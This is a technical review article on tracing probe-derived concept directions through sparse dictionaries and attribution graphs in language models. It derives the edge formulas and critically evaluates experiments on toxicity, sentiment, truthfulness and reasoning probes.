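# Tracing a probed concept direction through a sparse feature dictionary in a language model

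## Concept directions, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of its tools is the concept direction, a vector that tracks a concept inside a language model, such as whether a statement is true or whether a passage is toxic. Researchers can use the vector to detect the concept or to push the model towards it, but the vector alone doesn't show how the model arrived at the concept. Another tool is the attribution graph, which maps, for one prompt, which internal parts of the model fed into which others. Researchers nearly always build these graphs backwards from the model's next word, to show how the model produced it. Tracing a concept direction means building the graph backwards from the direction instead.

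### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. The vector then goes up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

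x after the layer = x + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it with one linear map and adds its result back with another. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with each token's "unembedding" vector. The result is the token's logit, the score that determines how probable it is as the next token.

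Nearly everything below depends on the residual stream being a sum. Because the dot product distributes over addition, for any fixed vector θ, θ · x splits exactly into a contribution from the embedding and one from each layer. But knowing that the MLP in layer 9 contributed a third of a score explains little, because that MLP does many unrelated things and the split doesn't show what caused its output.

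### Where a concept direction comes from

The simplest recipe needs two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. A researcher runs the model on both, records the activation (the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and token), averages each set and subtracts:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this on the LLaMA-2 models with plain statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", half of them true. The alternative is to train a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression, to find the weight vector that best separates the sets. Researchers call a linear classifier on activations a probe, and its weight vector is also a concept direction. With either method, the dot product of the direction with a new activation gives a concept score, which measures how strongly the concept registers at that layer and token.

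A steering vector is a concept direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model runs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scaled theirs so that adding one unit moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

Logistic regression and subtracting the means can give different vectors for the same concept, and Marks and Tegmark explain why. In their example, truth lies along one direction, and another feature that varies in the data lies along a second, non-orthogonal direction. Logistic regression tilts its vector away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the other feature, which improves classification. Subtracting the means recovers the truth direction in this scenario.

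Different methods can find nearly perpendicular directions for the same concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, compared the difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions for one concept in Llama-3.1-8B. Both directions separated the classes cleanly, but their average absolute cosine similarity across layers was 0.069, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees.

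The direction that best detects a behaviour is not always the one that best steers it. Bajwa and Poesio tested directions for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best, as earlier work had suggested. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, which they attribute partly to the data. So it makes little sense to speak of *the* deception direction of a model without saying how it was computed, and graphs traced from different versions may look quite different.

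Another, older concern is that a probe may have learned something merely correlated with its concept. Marks and Tegmark cite truth probes from earlier work that failed on sentences containing "not". In their own data from LLaMA-2-13B, the axis separating true from false statements about cities was, at one layer, roughly perpendicular to the axis for the same statements negated. One possibility they suggest is that the model represents "close association" in such cases, like that between Beijing and China, which tracks truth until a statement is negated. Even if a direction like that were traced carefully, the resulting graph would explain the wrong concept.

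### Sparse dictionaries

To be more specific than "the MLP in layer 9", an attribution graph needs smaller parts. Neurons are smaller, but most of them respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers try to find better units by training sparse dictionaries, which are auxiliary networks, on a finished model's activations without changing the model.

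The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has a large set of dictionary features, often tens of times more than the activation has dimensions, and each feature has an encoder vector e, which detects it, and a decoder vector d, which it writes. For an activation x, the strength of feature i is

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the SAE's reconstruction of x is

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here b and c are learned constants, and σ sets negative (or small) values to zero. Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x and penalises having many features active at once. If training goes well, a few dozen features out of many thousands are active on a given token, and a person can tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

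An SAE shows what a model represents at one place, which is a limitation when tracing how features at different places connect. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes this problem for SAE features on either side of an MLP. The earlier feature affects the later one through the MLP's thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the size of the effect changes from input to input. In the paper's example, a feature for Polish surnames matters for a later feature on one prompt. An experiment on that prompt alone cannot show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether there are prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one is inactive.

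Their remedy was the transcoder, which other researchers had proposed without exploring. It uses the same two equations with a different goal: x is now the input to the MLP, and the weighted sum has to reproduce the MLP's *output*. The transcoder then stands in for the MLP, and its features take over the nonlinear step. Between a feature s in one layer and a feature t in a later one, only additions and linear maps remain, and the direct contribution of s to t at the same token is

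zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The dot product in brackets depends only on the weights, so only zₛ, the strength of the earlier feature, varies between prompts. If zₛ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input.

Dunefsky and colleagues built the first transcoder circuits this way in GPT2-small, which has about 120 million parameters, and trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion. Transcoder features do not seem to be harder to interpret than SAE features. The researchers inspected 50 random features of each kind from one small model, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

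A later kind of dictionary goes a step further. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer but has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to ℓ:

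ŷ(ℓ) = Σ zᵢ dᵢ(ℓ), over every feature i in layers 1 to ℓ

Models often preserve information by amplifying it over successive layers. Per-layer transcoders represent this information with a nearly identical feature in each of those layers, which clutters the graph. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent it with a single feature.

Training a CLT takes a lot of computation, which limits what outsiders can trace. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model of 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for a larger CLT on a model of 9 billion. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a large open collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five models, up to 27 billion parameters,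 but CLTs only for the two smallest, at 270 million and 1 billion.

### Building an attribution graph

To build an attribution graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first replace each MLP with its transcoder reconstruction. The resulting model only roughly matches the original. With their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model, its top choice of next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. They therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token, which makes the model match the original exactly on that one prompt. The added pieces appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outputs but no inputs.

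Two sources of nonlinearity remain between features. Attention computes a pattern of how much each token draws on each earlier one, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the pattern and the divisor at their values on the prompt. A frozen attention head multiplies a vector from an earlier token by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight, then adds the result to the current token. Every route from one feature to another is therefore a chain of fixed linear maps.

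The graph has nodes of four types: the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = zₛ × (dₛ · J eₜ)

where J adds up every linear route between the two places, whether it runs straight up the residual stream or through attention heads. When only the straight route exists, J drops out and the formula is the one from Dunefsky and colleagues. (For a CLT feature, one such term arises for each layer it writes to, and the edge is their sum.) The weights are exact under the freezing, so all the edges into a feature add up to its input before σ.

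In code, the calculation runs backwards from the target. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe placing the target's vector where the target reads the residual stream, running one backward pass, and taking the dot product of the resulting gradient with what each earlier node wrote. The vector is the encoder vector if the target is a feature, and the token's unembedding vector minus the vocabulary average if it is a logit, so that the graph shows what favoured this token over tokens in general. The procedure then repeats with features as targets until it reaches the embeddings.

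The raw graph is too large to read, because around a hundred features are active at each token and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, rescale the weights so that those into each node sum to one, and add up each node's influence on the output over paths of any length. They keep the nodes that make up about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that make up about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Because the method uses absolute values, a feature that suppressed the output counts as much as one that raised it.

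Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the pruned graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for outputting the right initial in the right position, and these lead to the output. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

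Agreement on the output is also guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the graph has found the model's real mechanism. Testing that requires intervening on the model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and compared the change in later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so graphs are a useful source of hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need to be tested by intervention.

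### What a graph of the next token can miss

The target here is a logit, as it nearly always is. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) starts by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. It also accepts other functions of the logits, such as the difference between two, but attribution still starts from the model's next-token prediction.

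This kind of graph can reveal concepts the model has not put into words. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the text "Someone who handles financial records is" and traced the next token, "an". In the largest model they traced, the graph contained features for "accountant", a word that had not yet appeared. These features appear in the graph because they influence the model's choice of "an" over "a".

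Many concepts that a model represents affect its next token only faintly or not at all. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) call this the "token bottleneck" in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They imagine a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform…", which the model completes with "removed". A graph traced from "removed" explains why the model produced that word. It does not directly explain how the model recognised the quotation as toxic, though a probe could well detect the toxicity clearly. Some toxicity features may still contribute to "removed", since platforms remove messages because they are abusive. If the report had instead gone on to give the date of the message, the graph would have been even less likely to include those features. Such cases matter to anyone who wants to monitor what a model represents as well as what it outputs.

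A concept direction can be the target of an attribution graph in place of a token's logit, because both enter the calculation as vectors to multiply with the residual stream. Palit and colleagues trace the direction itself, with the concept score as the target. Another approach first rewrites the direction as a weighted sum of a few dictionary vectors, using an algorithm such as gradient pursuit, and then traces those features. A more sceptical view is that a dictionary trained on activations is the wrong basis for directions, since a direction computed as the difference between two average activations is not itself an activation. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines why passing a steering vector straight through an SAE can mislead.

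The choice between these views depends on how much of a concept direction a few dictionary vectors can reproduce, because rewriting the direction as a combination of those vectors loses the rest. It also depends on how much of the concept score enters through error nodes, where tracing stops. The hardest question is whether the finished graph explains the direction or only the dictionary's approximation of it.

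## The case for tracing the direction itself

Researchers who trace the direction itself see no need to split it into dictionary features first. An attribution graph can start from any linear function of the residual stream, meaning the dot product of the activation with any fixed vector. Ordinary attribution graphs already start from one such function, a logit.

In the backward pass that Hanna and Ameisen describe, a probe's weight vector can replace a token's unembedding vector or a feature's encoder vector, entering at the layer where the probe is applied. On this view, one can trace a toxicity direction without first rewriting it as a sum of dictionary vectors, as one already does with the unembedding vector for "dog".

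### Deriving the edges

Let w be the concept direction scaled to length one, and let x be the residual stream at the layer and token where the probe reads. The concept score is

S = w · x

The residual stream is a running sum, so

x = embedding + attention outputs + MLP outputs

The transcoder splits each MLP output further, with ε for the error:

MLP output = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + ε

The attention outputs are harder to expand because they bring in information from other tokens. A frozen head adds Mx′ to the current token, where x′ is the residual stream of an earlier token and M is a fixed matrix. x′ is also a sum of an embedding, attention outputs and MLP outputs from lower layers, so we can expand it in the same way. Each round moves down at least one layer, so the process ends, leaving only embeddings, feature outputs, errors and constants. Each of these reaches the probe either directly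 or through a chain of fixed matrices.

Suppose that a feature with strength z and decoder vector d writes at an earlier token, and that one head copies its output to the probed token. The feature contributes w · M(zd) to the score. Transposing a matrix moves it to the other side of a dot product, so this equals

z × (d · Mᵀw)

The vector Mᵀw is the concept direction carried back to the place where the feature writes. Usually many routes lead from a feature to the probe. Adding up the carried-back vectors for all of them gives J w, where J is the same sum of linear routes as in an ordinary attribution graph. The edge from a feature s to the concept score is then

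A(s→S) = zₛ × (dₛ · J w)

This is the formula for an edge between two features, with w in place of the later feature's encoder vector. Embeddings and error nodes have no separate strength, so Ameisen and colleagues use the node's whole vector in place of zₛdₛ. For a CLT feature, the edge is again the sum of the terms for the layers the feature writes to.

Together the edges add up to the score:

S = edges from features + edges from embeddings + edges from error nodes + constants

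The constants are the transcoders' learned constants c, any biases in the attention layers and any constants that normalisation adds, each multiplied by the carried-back direction. If the probe is a classifier with an intercept and the researcher wants to explain its full output, the intercept is also a constant. The encoder biases are not included because zₛ already reflects their effect on how strongly a feature is active. They enter one step further back, when the features themselves become targets, as in the similar derivation that *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives for models that process images.

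In a made-up example, the concept score is 10. One feature has a strength of 3, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 2 with the carried-back direction, so it adds 6. Another has a strength of 4 and a dot product of −0.5, so it subtracts 2. The embeddings add 1.5, the error nodes 3.5 and the constants 1, which brings the total to 10.

The derivation does not require w to resemble a decoder vector or a combination of a few of them. The dictionary supplies the sources, and w only measures how far each source moved the residual stream along the direction. So a dictionary with no "toxicity" feature can still yield an exact set of edges into a toxicity score.

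The concept score is also a simpler target than a feature. An inactive feature doesn't appear in the graph because the activation function σ sets it to zero. The score has no such cutoff, so a researcher can trace a strongly negative score to find out what lowered it.

The edges between features don't depend on the target, so for a given prompt, the full graph for the next token and the full graph for a concept score share every edge between features below the probed layer. Hanna and colleagues need one backward pass per target, so adding a concept score to an existing graph takes one more pass. The two graphs look different after pruning, which keeps the nodes with the most influence on each target.

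The sum accounts exactly for the score only on the prompt being traced. If a researcher removes a feature whose edge is 6, the score may not fall by 6, because later features and attention patterns may also change. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. The sum can also be exact even if much of the score comes through error nodes.

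### An earlier method without a dictionary

Researchers carried vectors backwards through language models before attribution graphs existed. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) started from an "observable", their term for any linear function of the logits. For example, the logit for "she" minus the logit for "he" can be used to study gendered pronouns. They carried the observable back through the unembedding matrix and then through the attention heads on a chosen path, with the same transposing step as above. They replaced each MLP on the path with a linear approximation around a chosen input, because MLPs are not linear. The result is a vector at an earlier layer whose dot product with the activation there estimates what that path contributes to the observable.

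They wanted to find concept directions with almost no data, since training a probe takes many labelled examples. They compared their method with probing on predicting pronouns, detecting programming languages and predicting political parties, and their method did better when data were scarce. They also found that a model used the same features to predict pronouns and occupations from names, which helps to explain its gender bias about occupations.

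With two such vectors y₁ and y₂ at the same layer, one can estimate how closely two tasks go together without running the model. Dunefsky and Cohan define a "coupling coefficient":

C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ · y₂) / ‖y₁‖²

This is the expected dot product with y₂ for an activation whose dot product with y₁ is 1. The same formula could compare a concept direction with a logit, once a researcher has traced both back to the same point in the model. But it assumes that activations are spread evenly over a sphere, and real activations probably aren't.

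The method produces a direction at an earlier layer but doesn't show which of that layer's many computations wrote along it. Its approximation of an MLP may also be inaccurate far from the chosen input. Transcoders, which Dunefsky later developed with other colleagues, help with both problems because their features replace the MLP and are sources a person can interpret. Still, the 2023 work supports the main claim of this view. It carried vectors through a model without a dictionary, so the dictionary's role in a concept-targeted graph is to name the sources.

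### Choosing the score to trace

A logit graph has an obvious starting point, the final layer at the last token, but a researcher tracing a concept score has to choose the layer, token, baseline and scale.

Only what the model writes to the residual stream before the point where the probe reads it can affect the probe's result. If a probe reads the output of layer 14, its graph has no features from layer 15 upwards. A CLT feature from layer 10 can write to every later layer, but only its writes up to layer 14 count towards its edge to the probe direction. The researcher also needs to know whether "layer 14" means the residual stream before or after that layer's MLP, since the wrong convention adds or drops a whole layer of features.

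Palit and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and chose the layer where the average probe score of texts with the concept rose most steeply, provided accuracy there was close to its peak. They did not choose by accuracy alone, since a probe at a late layer can be accurate because the residual stream still carries what much earlier layers wrote. In Gemma-2-2B, their method selected layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

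The rule can select a poor layer. For truthfulness in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it selected layer 1, where the probe was right 55.2% of the time on a balanced task, barely better than guessing. Vectors in the residual stream also tend to grow with depth, which may account for part of any rise in a raw score.

Finding where the model formed the concept may not require such a rule. A graph traced from a late layer still includes the early features, because their outputs remain in the sum. Grouping the edges by layer would show which layers contributed most. The choice of layer matters more because each layer has its own probe, and so its own direction to explain.

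The token position matters just as much, because a concept score is computed at one token. Palit and colleagues trained their probes on the last token of each text. Much of the evidence must reach that position through attention, and a trace with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain why the model moved it there. Tracing from an offensive word would probably give a simpler graph, with larger edges from the word's own embedding, but a probe trained on last tokens may not work well on words in the middle of a sentence. A researcher can also trace the average score over n tokens, which is still a linear function, by using w/n as the target at each token.

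A raw score also needs a baseline, because a score of 10 might be high for one probe and low for another. Palit and colleagues use the midpoint between the two classes' average scores as the classification threshold, and plot how scores change relative to layer 0. Subtracting a fixed number from the score adds a constant and leaves every edge unchanged. This differs from subtracting the average unembedding vector from a logit's vector, which changes the target and therefore the edges.

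Even a graph of the centred score doesn't show why this text scored higher than a neutral one. A feature that adds 4 to the score of every text would have a large edge in every graph, even though it doesn't help tell the classes apart. To explain a difference, one would have to subtract a comparison text's edges from this text's edges. This is easiest when the two texts are identical except at one point. Even then, the attention patterns may differ, so a change in an edge can come from the feature's strength, the attention pattern or both.

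Scaling the direction w is harmless by comparison, because doubling w doubles every edge without changing the ranking or the pruning. Palit and colleagues scale their directions to length one, which makes the edges easier to compare between concepts. But if researchers rescaled each dimension of the activations before training the probe, they must also apply that rescaling to w before tracing, or w will point the wrong way.

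A logit is computed from the residual stream after a final normalisation step, while a probe is usually applied to the raw stream, so the graph should not apply that step to the probe. A mistake here may change the direction only slightly. Dunefsky and Cohan computed their vectors with and without differentiating through LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, and the cosine similarity between the two versions never fell below 0.998. They also proved a bound on the expected angle between the versions for a randomly chosen direction, which is about 2.4 degrees at the width of Gemma-2-2B. Their theorem leaves out the learned scale that many models apply to each dimension, which could tilt the direction further.

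Finally, researchers should report accuracy for the same direction they trace. Palit and colleagues traced the plain difference between the class averages, but measured accuracy with a version corrected for how the activations vary within each class. They had a fair reason to trace the plain version, since earlier work had found it more closely tied to the model's outputs. But the 90% accuracy for the toxicity probe at layer 22 is therefore the accuracy of the corrected version, not of the direction traced in the graph.

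### Steering vectors as targets and as sources

A steering vector v can be either the target or the source of a graph. When v is the target, it serves only as a direction to measure along. The model runs unmodified, and the graph shows which features contributed to the residual stream along v. When v is the source, the researcher adds it to the residual stream, and the graph shows what this changes in later layers.

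The two uses compare v with different parts of the dictionary. As a target, v meets the decoder vectors of earlier features, in the formula derived above. As a source, it meets the encoder vectors of later ones. Adding αv changes the input to a later feature t directly by

α × (v · J eₜ)

so long as the attention patterns and divisors stay frozen. Steering is often strong enough to change both, and to switch on features that were inactive before. For this reason researchers often run the steered model and look at what changed, without relying on the linear formula.

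*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is an example of the second use. It studies whether a model can report that researchers have added a concept's steering vector to its activations. The researchers tested transcoder features by removing them from steered runs and by copying their steered activations into unsteered runs. The 200 features that most directly promoted the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection in either test. But when the researchers removed a set of fewer than 200 features that directly suppressed "Yes", the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. A large direct edge to the output was a poor guide to what caused the answer. Edges into a concept score may mislead in the same way, so they also need testing by intervention.

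Neither graph can replace the other. Adding a vector may change the model's behaviour a great deal even if the model rarely writes along it by itself. Tracing such a vector as a target would give a small score and a graph with little in it, but this would not be evidence that steering with it fails.

### Custom targets in circuit-tracer

According to Decode Research's release notes (*Releases*), circuit-tracer 0.4.0, released in February 2026, can start a graph from any vector as wide as the residual stream, not only from functions of the logits. Researchers no longer have to write their own code to do this.

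The example in the release notes is the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors, which belongs at the final residual stream, where logit targets enter the calculation. A probe from a middle layer belongs at that layer, but software cannot tell from the vector alone which layer it came from, because the residual stream has the same width at every layer. If the program placed a layer 14 probe where logits go, the graph would explain how far the *final* residual stream points along the probe's direction. It would include features from layer 15 upwards, and possibly the final normalisation, and it would look like any other attribution graph.

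A probe from a middle layer needs a backward pass that starts at the probe's layer and token, without the final normalisation. Pruning must also select features by their influence on the concept score. Palit and colleagues, who built their graphs with circuit-tracer, describe keeping the features that account for 80% of the effect on "the final logit". Presumably the concept score replaces the logit in their concept graphs. Otherwise, pruning could remove features that matter to the concept but not to the next token.

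Because the sum is exact, a researcher can check the trace by computing the concept score directly from the activation and comparing it with the total of all edges and constants before pruning. A mismatch means that something is missing or in the wrong place, but the totals can match even when the sources are wrong, because error nodes hold whatever the reconstruction left out, and a missing term can be counted as error. In January 2026, circuit-tracer's developers fixed a bug that had inflated error nodes in this way. When computing the errors, the library had ignored the skip connection that some transcoders have, a linear map straight from the MLP's input to its output.

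## What experiments with probe-seeded graphs have found

Researchers have run few experiments with graphs traced from a probe, and most of the evidence comes from a study Palit and colleagues released in August 2026. This section starts with an older experiment on a classifier, which shows what such a graph can be used for and how hard it is to test one fairly.

### A classifier with its gender features removed

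In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced a linear classifier through SAE features in Pythia-70M. The classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by learning gender, and it mostly did. On a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time.

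Marks and colleagues used a somewhat different method from a transcoder graph. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and kept whatever the SAEs missed as error nodes. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on their target, the classifier's loss, which measures how far the classifier was from the right answer. The resulting circuit had 67 features. After reading the texts that activate each one, they judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.

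They then removed those 55 features from the model, a procedure they call SHIFT. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data after the removal raised accuracy to 93.1%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. A person reading the graph could therefore repair the classifier without any labelled examples of male nurses.

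However, the task was easier than it looked. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, researchers repeated the experiment but removed only the 10 features right after the embedding, before the model has computed anything. Accuracy still reached 85.6%. They also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe, which scored 93.7% with no SAE. They criticize the dataset, not SHIFT. If a concept depends on a few words, a graph that leads back to those words is correct but shows little more than a word list would.

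### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues trace a concept score with a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers), using openly available CLTs.

The dataset for each concept contains 10,000 short texts, half with the concept and half without. The toxicity set pairs offensive sentences with cleaned-up versions. The sentiment set consists of film reviews. The truthfulness set combines true and false statements from three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, including the one about cities. The reasoning set contrasts questions that require combining facts with trivia questions that require recalling a single fact.

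The main experiments used the layers that the steepest-rise rule selected, but the researchers also traced 100 prompts per concept at every layer, which gave about 10,400 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. With the transcoders already trained, the Gemma experiments took roughly 37 hours on a single A100 GPU, so repeating them would not take much computing time.

### Removing features from the two graphs

The central experiment used 50 prompts per concept. For each prompt, Palit and colleagues traced one graph from the concept score and another from the logit of the next token. They pruned both graphs and grouped the features by whether they appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the logit's graph, or in both. They then removed each group in turn, measured the concept score, and checked whether the model's most likely next token had changed.

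The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Each cell shows the average concept score after removal, followed by the share of prompts on which the next token changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity (layer 22) | Sentiment (layer 21) | Reasoning (layer 15) | Truthfulness (layer 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 28.3 | −21.4 | 41.9 |
| Probe graph only | 41.3, 0% | −12.1, 0% | −16.4, 0% | 29.8, 25% |
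| Logit graph only | 101.8, 100% | 28.7, 100% | −20.9, 92% | 41.8, 100% |
| Both graphs | 36.5, 38% | 0.6, 30% | −11.2, 17% | 2.9, 67% |

The effects of removing probe-only and logit-only features were most clearly separated for toxicity. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% and never changed the next token, while removing about 347 logit-only features changed the next token every time but barely changed the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts relies partly on the same mechanisms as producing text.

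The reasoning score was negative before the researchers removed anything. They interpret this as the probe detecting an absence of reasoning in these prompts, but a negative raw score doesn't establish that, because their classification threshold is not zero.

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the logit-only features changed the next token every time for all four concepts, while removing the probe-only features never did. The scores are harder to interpret. Toxicity fell from 0.43 to −0.10, as expected. Truthfulness did not change, but it had only about 11 probe-only features at layer 1, where the probe barely worked. Sentiment started at −0.47, since the prompts were all negative reviews, and rose to +2.40. The sentiment score thus changed sign and grew about fivefold in magnitude, although Palit and colleagues describe this as the correct reduction in magnitude.

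### How much of the separation is built in

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and produces its next word with separate circuits.

The table supports a weaker claim, because part of the pattern follows from how they sorted the features.

Features after the probed layer cannot affect the concept score, so if the logit-only group includes any, removing them cannot change the score. For truthfulness, 11 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B and 14 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B come after the probe. Palit and colleagues write that they extracted both graphs "at" the chosen layer, which might mean they left later features out of the logit graph, but they don't break the groups down by layer. The sentiment probe in Llama-3.2-1B avoids this problem because it is at the last layer. Removing the logit-only features there moved the score only from −0.47 to −0.48, which supports their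 conclusion, although the probe was right just 63.0% of the time.

Selection affects the results for earlier layers too. An early-layer feature is logit-only because pruning removed it from the probe's graph for having little estimated influence on the probe score. Probe-only features are those with a lot of estimated influence on the score and little on the logit. The experiment therefore confirms that the graph's estimates predict the effects of interventions, which is a useful check because the estimates assume frozen attention patterns. But a meaningless direction might produce much the same separation.

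Tracing a graph from a random direction would test this, but Palit and colleagues did not do it. They also did not remove 190 random active features, which would show how much losing *any* 190 features changes the score and the next token. They used random features only as a baseline for how often the same features recur across prompts.

The bottom row of the table also counts somewhat against the idea of separate circuits. For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features moved the score more than removing the probe-only features did. For truthfulness, removing the shared features (about 190) lowered the score by 38.9, while removing the probe-only features (about 168) lowered it by 12.0. Many of the features that most affect the score therefore also affect the next token.

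The measure of behaviour is also coarse, because a large fall in a token's probability counts as no change if the token remains the most likely one. Zero changes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Some of the averages seem to come from a different number of prompts, since 25% and 67% are not possible shares of 50.

Palit and colleagues do not report how much of each concept score came through error nodes, and their results are consistent with a good deal of untraced activity. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 61 and removing the shared ones lowered it by 66. These drops total 127, more than the whole score of 102.5. Without the error nodes' share, we can't tell whether everything else, including the error nodes, lowered the score by about 25 or whether removing one group changed what the other contributed.

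It is also unclear which directions the paper traced. The main text describes making the four directions perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each direction its overlap with the ones before it, but the appendix describes using the plain difference of means for every graph. With Gram–Schmidt, a direction would depend on the order of the concepts, and sentiment could lose whatever it shares with toxicity. The paper reports that no two corrected directions had a cosine similarity above 0.069 and treats this as a fact about the model, but the correction is designed to make the directions perpendicular. Only the similarities before correction could support that claim, and the paper doesn't report them.

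### What the traced features respond to

A graph may still help show what a probe relies on, even if the separation is partly built in. Palit and colleagues tested this by predicting each prompt's score, relative to the classification threshold, from which features were present in its graph. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, on 100 prompts and 100 features per concept.

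The method worked well for toxicity. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86. Two features in the first layer contributed most to the predicted score. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity, and the other responds to swear words and slurs. Each was present in about half the prompts and shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points.

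The graphs showed that the probe relied on such words, which the design of the data alone would not have revealed. Palit and colleagues chose paired sentences so that the probe would have to detect an intent to harm rather than the topic. But the sentences in a pair differ mainly in their offensive wording, and the graphs lead back to that wording. The toxicity probe seems to detect mainly swear words and insults, much as the 2024 classifier detected mainly gendered words.

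Prediction was weaker for the other concepts. For truthfulness, the rank correlation peaked at 0.66, at layer 12. For sentiment, the regression explained at most 23% of the variance in scores, and only 8% at the probe's own layer. For reasoning, it never explained more than 14%. Palit and colleagues think the sentiment scores were hard to predict because a film review's sentiment depends on the whole sentence, including negation and metaphor, which a list of features cannot capture. They think the features that mark reasoning vary too much from prompt to prompt.

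A simpler possibility is that the weak results for sentiment and reasoning reflect the regression's inputs more than the graphs. The regression used only whether a feature was present, not how strongly it was active or how large its edge was. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that they discarded the strengths. The concept score is an exact sum of edges, so a prediction from the edges themselves would miss only what came through error nodes, embeddings and pruned features.

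The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews. It probably detects that a text is a film review, so this is another case of the baseline problem. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) avoids this problem by tracing the gap between two classes, though without sparse features. The study split the difference in score between prompts about made-up and real entities into contributions from each layer. MLPs accounted for 42.3 points of the gap and attention for 7.5, and most of the MLP contribution came from layers 18 to 25.

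A reasoning feature at layer 11 appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts but no trivia prompts. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the probe may partly be detecting a style of question.

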